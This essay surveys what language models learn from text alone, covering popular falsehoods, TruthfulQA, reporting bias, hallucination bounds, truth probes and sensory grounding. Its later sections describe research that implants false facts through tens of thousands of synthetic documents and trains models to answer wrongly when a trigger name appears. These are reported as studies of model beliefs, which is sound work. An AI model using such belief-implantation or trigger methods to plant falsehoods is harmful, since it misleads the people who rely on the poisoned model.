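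The claim about reference still holds for text alone, because this octopus needs a camera, but the camera may not have to add much. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study that found accurate linear mappings between 12 language models trained only on text and 14 vision models trained only on images, and the match improved as the models grew. In another study, a linear mapping from a vision model into a language model was often enough for the language model to write accurate captions. Text-only training had evidently produced a structure close to the one that images produce.

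These mappings depend on some favorable conditions. Learning a linear mapping usually requires examples of words paired with pictures, which show what the words refer to in a way that text alone does not. Matching without pairs avoids this, but the researchers still gave the program the same ten categories on both sides, so every word had a match. Ramidi and Scharp add that similar methods for turning data into vectors may create some of the resemblance. The degree of alignment also varies widely. In one of the studies they cite, the correlation between word similarities in a language model and those in recordings of brain activity was only about 0.09.

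The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, the best-known theoretical explanation, makes a stronger assumption. It proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on the same statistical model of reality. The proof treats words, images and sounds as observations of the same underlying events. It assumes that each event produces exactly one observation of each kind, and that different events always produce different observations. "Coconut" and "driftwood" would then occur together in text exactly as often as coconuts and driftwood do in pictures. But the assumption also means that text leaves out nothing about an event. Even the weather diary violates it, since the diarist sometimes writes "umbrella" on a dry day.

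Ramidi and Scharp argue that a shared structure need not reflect the fundamental nature of reality. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have almost the same neighbors, such as the words for serpents and monsters, and pictures of dragons have similar neighbors too. Ramidi and Scharp attribute this to common patterns in how people experience the world and then write and draw. Words and pictures can therefore match closely whether they are about coconuts, which people have seen, or dragons, which people have only heard about.

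## Popular falsehoods: predicting what people say when they are wrong

Millions of people have written about dragons, but most of them know that dragons are imaginary. Other falsehoods get into text because the writers believe them, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Suppose 70% of the answers to a question repeat a myth and 30% give the truth. The optimal predictor gives the two answers exactly those probabilities, so its average loss is

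0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) = 0.88 bits

A predictor that puts 99% on the truth and 1% on the myth does much worse:

0.7 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.99) = 4.66 bits

Suppose a question has two possible answers and 30% of writers give the true one. A network that starts by giving each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of one bit. As training lowers the loss to 0.88 bits, the network's probability for the true answer falls from 50% to 30%. On a question that 90% of writers get right, training raises that probability from 50% to 90%. Better prediction therefore makes a model more or less accurate depending on whether most writers are right.

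The balance also depends on who is writing. Suppose a quarter of the answers come from reference works, which repeat the myth 10% of the time, and the rest come from casual pages, which repeat it 90% of the time. The overall share is still 70%, but a predictor that can distinguish the two kinds of page has an average loss of only 0.47 bits. It must encode both answers and where each is likely to appear, but its loss doesn't depend on which one is true.

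### A diarist who follows the forecast

The diarist in the earlier example chose between "umbrella" and "walk" according to the actual weather. A second diarist never looks outside and relies on a forecast instead, writing "umbrella" 80% of the time when the forecast is for rain and 10% of the time when it is for dry weather. Rainy and dry days are equally likely, and the forecast is right on 90% of rainy days and 90% of dry days.

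For a predictor that knows the forecast, the actual weather adds nothing. After a forecast of rain, the chance of "umbrella" is 0.8 even if the sun is shining. But a predictor that doesn't know the forecast can use the weather to guess it:

P("umbrella" | rain) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

P("umbrella" | dry) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

Now suppose the forecaster's mistakes have a pattern. The wind blows in from the sea on one day in ten, wet or dry. The forecast is always wrong on those days and right on all the others.

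| What the predictor knows about the day | Average surprise (bits) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.993 |
| the wind | 0.993 |
| the weather | 0.750 |
| the weather and the wind | 0.595 |
| the forecast | 0.595 |
| the forecast, the weather and the wind | 0.595 |

The wind helps predict what the forecaster said only when combined with the weather, and the two together determine it exactly. A predictor without access to the forecast does best if it has information about both what the weather was and when the forecaster gets it wrong.

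How much a fact helps with prediction depends on how closely people's beliefs follow it. If the forecaster chose each forecast by tossing a coin, knowing the weather would not help. The forecast in this example carries 0.53 bits of information about the rain, so by the data-processing inequality the day's entry can carry at most that much.

Most people who repeat the myth about knuckles, unlike the owner of the frozen bowl, have never examined what they are writing about, and would probably repeat it whatever the medical facts were. A model of joints would be more useful for predicting the results section of a study comparing people who crack their knuckles with people who don't.

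### TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether language models repeat popular falsehoods. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects including health, law and superstition, and did the grading themselves. An answer counted as truthful if it contained nothing false, so "No comment" passed. They also recorded whether each answer was informative.

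| Size of GPT-3 (parameters) | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

A person with internet access gave truthful answers 94% of the time. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model described what a mirror is, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The last column shows that the small models were no better informed. They more often gave true but useless answers where the larger models gave relevant but false ones.

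The comparison was somewhat unfair to the largest GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues had dropped draft questions that it consistently answered correctly. But they had not filtered the questions against the GPT-Neo/J models, whose truthfulness also fell with size, from 43.6% at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion. When they changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. These results fit the myth calculation, although Lin and colleagues did not count how often the training text repeated each falsehood.

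With the same weights, the largest GPT-3's share of truthful answers rose to 58% when the prompt encouraged truthful answers and fell to 12.5% when it encouraged false ones. Much of the improvement came from noncommittal replies, however, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only to 21%.

Lin and colleagues reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind later trained more truthful models, which reversed the trend. Anthropic built the effect of an "honest" prompt into its model's weights, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences, and DeepMind filtered Gopher's training text more heavily. In all three families, the largest models improved with size on a multiple-choice version of the test, but Anthropic's model without the built-in prompt still got worse with size. The decline therefore came from imitating a particular body of text, and developers could reverse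 it by changing either the text or the objective.

TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. *DISCO* (2025) describes a revised version with 791 questions, each offering a choice between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses* (2026) scores DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at about 0.67 on its own accuracy measure, which isn't comparable with the 2021 percentages. Both models also had training beyond next-token prediction.

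### Predicting people or predicting events

In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued more generally that training brings a model closer to the distribution of text on the web, including its errors. At first, learning what is true also improves prediction. A model that learns arithmetic, for example, will get most sums right and predict them better. Eventually, further improvement comes from learning in detail how writers go wrong, which moves the model's predictions away from the truth.

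Millidge gives the example of a text that begins "The solution to alignment is", where alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. Even a model that had found the solution should give it a low probability, because the people who write such sentences don't have it. Presenting the text as part of a textbook published in 2050 would not help much, since anyone who writes such a text today is making it up. Training a model to answer questions changes whose words it predicts, but the imagined answerer doesn't have to know everything either.

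Millidge was replying to claims like the one janus had made in Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022). janus argued that if loss fell far enough, a model would have to learn every pattern in language, including common-sense reasoning and the use of all recorded knowledge. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because janus also wrote that a smarter predictor can still predict less intelligent systems. A model could therefore represent the truth and still assign the myth a probability of 70%. Millidge allows that models may contain discoveries nobody has written down, but points out that a prompt will elicit them only if they are likely continuations.

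Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, doubts that language models have this knowledge at all. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he told Patel that they imitate people who have a model of the world without having one themselves. He said they can predict "what a person would say" but not what will happen. He argued that a learner needs to make a prediction, see what happens, and adjust. In his view, a language model gets no such correction during a conversation, and nothing in its training defines the right thing to say.

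Patel objected that next-token prediction involves making a prediction and then updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. That is a real difference, but many texts record what the world did. A rain gauge log records rainfall, so predicting its next entry means predicting the weather. Sutton's description fits the log less well than it fits the diarist who follows the forecast. His point about correction is stronger, because a model that learns from a fixed collection of text can't check a doubtful claim by observing the world.

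### What it takes to predict a mistake

One reply to Millidge and Sutton is that errors are hard to predict without knowing the truth. Yudkowsky similarly argued that predicting a mistake takes more skill than making it. In the sea wind example, the forecaster's errors depend on the weather, so a model of the weather helps to predict them.

But some errors don't depend on the truth in this way. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, and so writes 52 − 17 = 45. A predictor can get 45 by applying the pupil's rule without working out the right answer, 35. It needs the correct method only because other pupils use it, and to predict the whole class it must also work out which pupil is writing.

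Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched these frequencies would split the probability it assigned to solutions equally between the correct one and all the possible wrong ones combined.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59% of pairs. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, it did so in 49%, or almost exactly half after adjusting for the length of the solutions. As the false rule became more common, the model preferred the false solution more often, in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false and in 90% when 80% were.

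These models somewhat favored the truth over errors they couldn't predict, but usually not over a coherent falsehood. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem, where the correct solution received 56%. Even the 59% is only slightly above the 50% that optimal prediction would give. The truth's advantage in this experiment came from how the networks learned, and a better predictor of the same text would not have had it.

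### Looking for truth inside the model

Encoding whether a statement is true may help a predictor with later statements, even when it has to predict false ones. In the example with two kinds of page, suppose a page answers a second question for which the shares are the same. The chance that its second answer repeats a myth is 30% if its first answer was true and 87% if its first answer was a myth, because a page that has repeated one myth is probably a casual one.

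*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed that this incentive can create a linear encoding of truth. The researchers trained small transformers on pairs of invented facts. In 99% of pairs both facts were right, and in the rest both were random. The networks memorized the right facts within about 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could separate true statements from false ones, and the networks became less confident about the second fact when the first was wrong.

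They found a similar effect in Meta's Llama 3 8B. After two false sentences, the model gave the correct ending of the next sentence about a quarter of the probability it gave after true ones. Shifting the model's activity in the direction that separates true from false raised that probability, so the model appears to use this encoding of truth.

However, "true" in this theory means whatever claim is most common in the training text. If 70% of writers repeat a myth, the same mechanism would encode the myth as true. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also indirect. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labeled "certainly false" appear together in news articles about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, so the article itself may be correct.

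Researchers have also trained models to give wrong answers even when the models had the information to give right ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could usually still recover the right answer. On a standard measure of how well a score separates true from false, the best probe closed 89% of the gap between prompts with "Bob" and prompts without it. In a simpler test, Jayabahu (*The Truth Was Never Gone*, 2026) found that a probe could read the true value in a model that always gave a rival false answers, though the prompt had stated that value.

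These models also had to answer truthfully in other contexts, so retaining the right answer was useful. It is less clear whether an ordinary model that repeats a myth also encodes the truth. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) finds that models and probes disagree mostly when one of them is uncertain, and only occasionally when both are confident. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) warns that a probe may pick up common beliefs, because these correlate with truth in the training text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) finds that encodings of truth depend on a statement's superficial resemblance to familiar text.

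Context can reverse how a model encodes factuality. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a role play in which a model explained the spiritual power of chakras and later called itself a god. On questions related to the conversation, the direction that had marked factual answers as factual came to mark them as nonfactual. This would make sense if the model tracks what the current speaker believes, since those beliefs help predict what comes next.

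### Training models on invented facts

The most direct way to test whether a model can tell truth from consistent false text is to write such text and train the model on it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts. For each one, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, then had a language model turn the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text, usually on one false fact at a time.

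The facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some were about events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were false accounts of earlier events, or technical claims such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, such as gravity following an inverse-cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

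The researchers gave the models tasks that depended on the false fact but didn't mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. The researchers then challenged the models in several ways and used probes to check whether the models encoded the false facts the same way as true ones.

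| Test | Plausible falsehoods | Falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | the model usually relied on them | the model relied on them less |
| A warning that its training had included something false | little effect | some beliefs gave way |
| Finding the error in a text that stated the falsehood | the model usually missed it | the model often found it |
| Probe trained on ordinary true and false statements | usually read them as true | often still read them as false |
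| Probe trained to detect implanted falsehoods | missed all of those about recent events and three of five about earlier ones | detected them |

The last test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained on many facts at once. The invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style, so its success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehood.

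A model can treat the same claim as true in one task and false in another. In the gravity example, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, on six of the more plausible falsehoods, and letting it reason longer about its answers made almost no difference. In one case, it mentioned that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

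The probability that the original model gave a falsehood before training best predicted whether it would take hold, explaining around 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. Attributing the documents to real institutions, fictional ones or none made little difference, but making them more consistent with each other helped considerably.

A likely reason is that an invented decision by a golfer conflicts with a few news reports, whereas an inverse-cube law conflicts with much of what the model has learned about orbits, tides and falling objects. Training on a large body of text can therefore protect a model somewhat against falsehoods with many implications, but much less against an isolated one, because little else in the text would be different if it were true.

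Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs that such models internally reject what they have learned. They translated activity in the middle layers of the smaller Qwen3-8B into the words it pointed toward, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". After the model was trained on documents about one false fact, few of these words appeared when it processed text based on that fact. They did appear for false facts it had not been trained on, so the training had not removed its ability to mark claims as false.

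## The colour of sheep: facts that people rarely write down

A collection of text can be entirely true and still mislead anyone who treats it as a sample of the world. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed". Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used such counts to illustrate *reporting bias*, the gap between how often things happen or are true and how often people write about them. Phrases like "my eyes" are about 390 times as common as phrases like "my spleen", though nearly everyone has both. "Was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time".

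Gordon and Van Durme also compared mentions of crashes with US accident figures for 2006. The last column divides one by the other.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in the text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The ratios are rough because the text also covers other years and countries, but the ratio for airplanes is about 18,000 times the ratio for cars.

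Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons for the bias. People leave out what their readers already know, as Grice's principles predict, and they write about what interests them. They don't mention that a man they met has two legs, for example. An unusual fact can also go unmentioned if it is trivial, such as a scratch on somebody's left arm. A program that treats frequency in text as frequency in the world will therefore make errors that vary by subject. Cyc, a hand-built database of general knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that period.

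### Black sheep and white sheep

Most sheep are white, but the phrase "black sheep" outnumbers "white sheep" by about 25 to 1 in English, according to Hal Daumé's blog post *language bias and black sheep* (2016). The ratio is 12 to 1 in German and 3 to 1 in French, while in Korean "white sheep" is more common, by 1.5 to 1. Many of the English examples refer to films rather than animals.

Suppose every mention did refer to an animal. The ratio in text would then be the product of two other ratios:

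black : white in text = (black : white in the world) × (how often writers mention black : how often they mention white)

If one sheep in twenty is black and the rest are white, writers must mention a black sheep's colour 475 times as often as a white sheep's to produce 25 mentions of "black sheep" for each mention of "white sheep". If half of all sheep were black, a factor of 25 would be enough. The two phrase counts can't distinguish these cases, because their ratio is the product of two unknowns: the ratio of black sheep to white sheep, and how much more often writers mention the colour of a black one.

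A commenter on Daumé's post searched the web for "most sheep are white" and found 64 results. "Most sheep are black" had two, and neither made that claim. Another commenter, the computer scientist Adam Kalai, checked a set of word vectors trained on Google News and found that "sheep" was closer to "white" than to "black". Those vectors reflect all the words that appear near "sheep", so one common phrase like "black sheep" doesn't determine them.

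An optimal predictor can account for reporting bias. It should assign a high probability to "black" in a sentence about the family disgrace and to "white" after "most sheep are". The bias is a problem when someone treats the probability of "black sheep" as an estimate of how many sheep are black. Information about the usual color also helps predict sentences that never mention it. A shepherd is more likely to lose sight of a flock in snow than in a green field, and a predictor that has the color wrong will assign that story too low a probability.

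### Testing models on what goes unsaid

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested early models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used published statistics to estimate how often people breathe, eat, get arrested and so on in a lifetime, then compared these frequencies with the models' scores for each verb. After "The person is", BERT gave "killed" the highest score. The models' scores were further from the estimated frequencies than simple phrase counts were, with a KL divergence of 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, compared with 2.94 for the counts.

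This is a poor test of prediction, because a writer who begins "The person is" rarely goes on to say that the person is breathing. But the models also predicted strange consequences. When the prompt described a man turning on a faucet, the largest GPT-2 sometimes continued with water gushing from the sink, and sometimes with "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere".

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people to rate how often 521 common objects appear in each of eleven colors. They also counted how often a color word came directly before each object's name in Google's collection of digitized books. A color word came before 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical color, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any color, such as shirts. "Green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

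Models of the time did no better than these phrase counts at naming an object's usual color. Their predictions also correlated more strongly with the counts than with people's ratings (about 0.63 versus 0.40 for single-color objects). Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone.

That conclusion did not hold for larger models. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, both trained on text alone. The table gives results for objects with one typical color. The prompts for GPT-3 and PaLM included five worked examples, while the scores for GPT-2 and RoBERTa come from the earlier experiment, which kept the best result from several prompts.

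| Source of the answer | Parameters | Correct color |
|---|---|---|
| phrase counts | | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa | 335 million | 42.9% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 40.4% |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 80.8% |

Some of the remaining errors came from flaws in the test. Of the ten PaLM errors that Liu and colleagues discuss, only one was a clear mistake, that picnic baskets are red. Without the five worked examples, which were about other objects, PaLM's score fell from 80.8% to 53.0%. Those examples can't have taught PaLM the color of a carrot, so it must have had much of this information already, and the examples helped it use that information.

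Liu and colleagues caution that the larger models might have memorized longer passages that state the usual colour. The models might also have learned that writers use "most" for what is typical. In either case they would still have learned the colour from text, though the first would involve less inference.

Researchers can't repeat this test cleanly on the best models of 2025 and 2026, because those models were also trained on images. *ColorGPT* (2025) reviews work in which recent GPT models' color judgments closely matched those of people with normal color vision, but GPT-4 had been trained on images too. The older models GPT-3 and PaLM remain better evidence of what models can learn from text alone.

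### Three kinds of unwritten fact

"People don't write it down" can mean several things, and they have different consequences for a predictor.

| Kind of fact | Example | Does the optimal predictor need it? | Can a network learn it from a limited sample of text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| rarely stated | a stranger's birthday | yes, wherever somebody might state it | only if the sample states it |
| implied by other facts | people normally have two legs | yes | yes, given enough sentences that depend on it |
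| without any effect on text | which way up a pebble lies on a lake bed | no | no |

Text can imply a fact that people rarely state, such as the colour of sheep. A person's birthday is harder to learn because almost nothing else people write depends on it.

### Facts that appear once

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the set. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source should therefore be about someone not yet in the set about 20% of the time. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one is new.

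A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies. A calibrated model of these statements should give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it hasn't seen. But it can't determine which of 365 dates is right for each new person, so nearly all of that 20% goes to wrong dates. As a result, about a fifth of the birthdays it generates will be false.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a general version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), where to hallucinate is to produce a plausible falsehood. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) restates the result, which is roughly

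share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The result assumes error-free training data. It applies to arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from the rest of the text, and gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic or in facts that appear many times. *Innovation* (2026) adds that the bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of possible statements missing from it.

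Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model that has only learned to predict text to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

The optimal predictor would seldom make these mistakes, because somebody who writes down a friend's birthday usually gets it right. Knowing the date would save it 8.5 bits compared with guessing among 365 days, far more than knowing the murderer's name saves in a novel. But a network can't work out the date from a person's job, hometown and friends, so it can't match the optimal predictor if the date wasn't in its training sample. Sutskever's argument is about facts that earlier text contains clues to, and it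 contains no clues to a stranger's birthday.

### Working out what nobody mentions

Facts that many sentences take for granted are easier to recover. Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that reveal what is normal without stating it:

- "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs.
- "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do.
- "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep at least once a day.
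- "The tree had no branches" would be an odd thing to write if most trees had none.

They also note that some basic knowledge may never be stated, because children learn it by handling things before they can talk. For example, solid objects keep their shape, and nobody can grab something that is out of reach. Such unwritten rules can still affect a great deal of text, because almost every story obeys them. A predictor that assigned a high probability to a prisoner picking up keys from across the room would have a higher loss on the rest of the escape.

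Early models were bad at using such clues. Shwartz and Choi added sentences about failed expectations to a test of cause and effect, which usually made the models' answers worse. One model rated as plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, "for some reason", the cook's eyes did not water. It had connected onions with tears but did not account for the effect of running out of them.

People born blind are a useful comparison because they learn about colors and distant objects largely from what others tell them. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted adults to compare animals by size, height, shape, texture and color. The groups agreed substantially on everything except color. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group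 judged bears to be larger than cows.

Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted people disagreed most about animals' color, even though color was the feature sighted people could most easily put into words. If blind people had simply remembered descriptions they heard, they should have done best on the features that are easiest to describe. Their pattern of answers suggested that they had instead reasoned from an animal's kind and way of life. Someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can infer that they have fur and wings. Kind is a much poorer guide to color, since some bears are white and others are black.

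This kind of inference leaves gaps in detail. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people differed more when judging the similarity of two birds, such as a crow and a dove, than when judging two places, such as a swamp and a bay. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* also found the largest differences for animals, although the two groups shared much of their knowledge.

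Blind people infer facts about appearance that nobody told them directly, which makes it less surprising that GPT-3 could work out the appearance of things it had never seen. Their success doesn't establish that text alone is enough, because a blind adult can also touch a cat, hear a horse and ask questions. A language model has only text, though it has read far more than anybody could hear in a lifetime.

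### Smell, touch and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with existing human ratings. The ratings covered qualities such as pleasantness and size, how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, and how much they use each of five parts of the body with it. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images.

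People also rate "flower" differently from one another, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between pairs of people as the standard. The table counts the qualities on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Training | General qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movements (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
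| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models with images improved most on qualities closely connected with sight, such as how easily people can picture a thing. The strength of that connection explained 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM to Gemini. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) take this as evidence that visual input adds something language lacks.

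Images are probably not the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of images, because the companies disclose little about how the models differ. GPT-4 also nearly matched people on taste, which has almost no correlation with sight in people's ratings. Gemini, which had learned from images too, stayed far behind people on taste.

Poor ratings don't necessarily mean that a model lacks the information. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, whose pattern of ratings across English words initially had a correlation of only 0.19 with the human pattern. Fine-tuning on people's ratings of 2,358 words raised the correlation to 0.72 on 1,572 other words. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the English result to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only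 the senses, but the model's ratings for movement also improved.

A rating for "trumpet" can't teach a model how much people use their mouths when they shout unless the model already represents something the two words share. So the original model must have encoded a good deal about sensory experience that didn't show in its ratings. Some of that could have come from images, since GPT-4o-mini can process them. But its original ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, so access to images had not been enough to make them accurate. Training on questions and answers about the senses helped very little, which suggests that the form of the task matters as much as its subject.

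### What reading adds to seeing

Training on text can also prepare a model to use images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters on text alone. They then attached a network that converts pictures into vectors and gave each combined system a relatively small amount of training on pictures with text. This visual training was the same for every model, so differences in the final scores reflected what each language model had learned from text.

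Larger models trained on more text generally did better on questions about pictures, but the subject of the text mattered too. Han and colleagues trained sixteen models with 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source. On tasks such as counting objects and judging their positions in space, the best results came from models trained on text heavy in reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or on text rich in descriptions of visible things, such as writing about art and food.

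A small amount of visual description was crucial, but adding more soon stopped helping, while more text involving reasoning continued to help. Han and colleagues conclude that visual ability consists of perceiving what a picture contains and reasoning about it. In their view, text develops the reasoning well, and this reasoning carries over to images. Perception comes from a broad mixture of text and depends more on the attached network and the visual training.

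These results conflict with the ratings less than they appear to, because Xu and colleagues asked how people experience things, while Han and colleagues measured how much training on text helps a model once it can process images. A model might learn a lot from text about how objects fit together in space but little about how strongly people associate them with smell.

Two features of the experiment limit how much we can attribute to the text. The attached network had learned from captioned pictures, so it already connected images with words. Han and colleagues also found that models can answer some visual questions without the picture, by guessing from the wording. Better evidence for text alone comes from earlier work they cite, in which language models wrote programs that drew objects and scenes. Researchers used the drawings to train vision systems that then worked on real photographs.

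### Facts with no effect on text

Suppose a pebble on the bottom of a lake lies with its flatter side either up or down, and nothing anybody writes depends on which. Knowing the pebble's position can't improve any prediction of text, so training doesn't reward a network for learning it. A network might have learned from other sentences that pebbles sink and tend to settle on a flat side. It could then give sensible odds for pebbles in general, but it couldn't distinguish this pebble from one that landed the other way.

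Facts that have no effect on text are probably rarer than they seem, at least among facts anyone would ask about. No amount of text would reveal the pebble's position unless it affected what someone wrote, which would happen as soon as a diver photographed the pebble and described the picture. Facts about smell and movement already affect text slightly, because people complain about wet dogs and compare perfumes. The large gain from fine-tuning on ratings would be hard to explain if ordinary text contained no trace of these facts. Most of them are hard to learn because the signal is weak, and more or different text could strengthen it.

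### A child's eyes and the internet

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text contains too little of what people know about the physical world for models to reach human-level intelligence by reading alone. He thinks they need to learn from sensory data such as video. To illustrate the point, he compares the text used to train a large model with what a four-year-old child has seen:

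30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

Both totals are close to 100 terabytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need roughly half a million years to finish the text, but the child takes in about as much data through the eyes in four years.

The usual reply is that bytes don't measure useful information. A child who watches a sleeping sheep for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by this count, but learns its colour in the first second. The text is redundant too. If all of it were as predictable as the collection on which the best models reach 0.71 bits per byte, a perfect compressor could fit it into about 8 terabytes. For any particular fact, the relevant quantity is its mutual information with the data, and the size of the data only sets an upper limit on that. Someone could watch sheep for years without learning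 that their stomachs have four chambers, which a sentence of fewer than forty letters can convey.

Defenders of the comparison can answer that redundancy helps learning. A child who sees the same cup from many angles can discover that it is one solid object. The child can also push the cup off a table and see what happens, which a reader of a fixed collection of text can't do. These are good reasons to expect video and action to teach some physical facts more efficiently than text. But they don't depend on the number of terabytes, and they don't show how many of those facts a model could also learn from text.

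People born blind receive almost none of the 115 terabytes of visual data in the calculation, yet they understand solid objects, find their way around and know a great deal about how animals look. Touch, hearing and movement must supply much of that understanding, which is consistent with LeCun's broader view that intelligence needs contact with the world. But the amount of visual data people receive is evidently a poor guide to how much of the physical world they understand.
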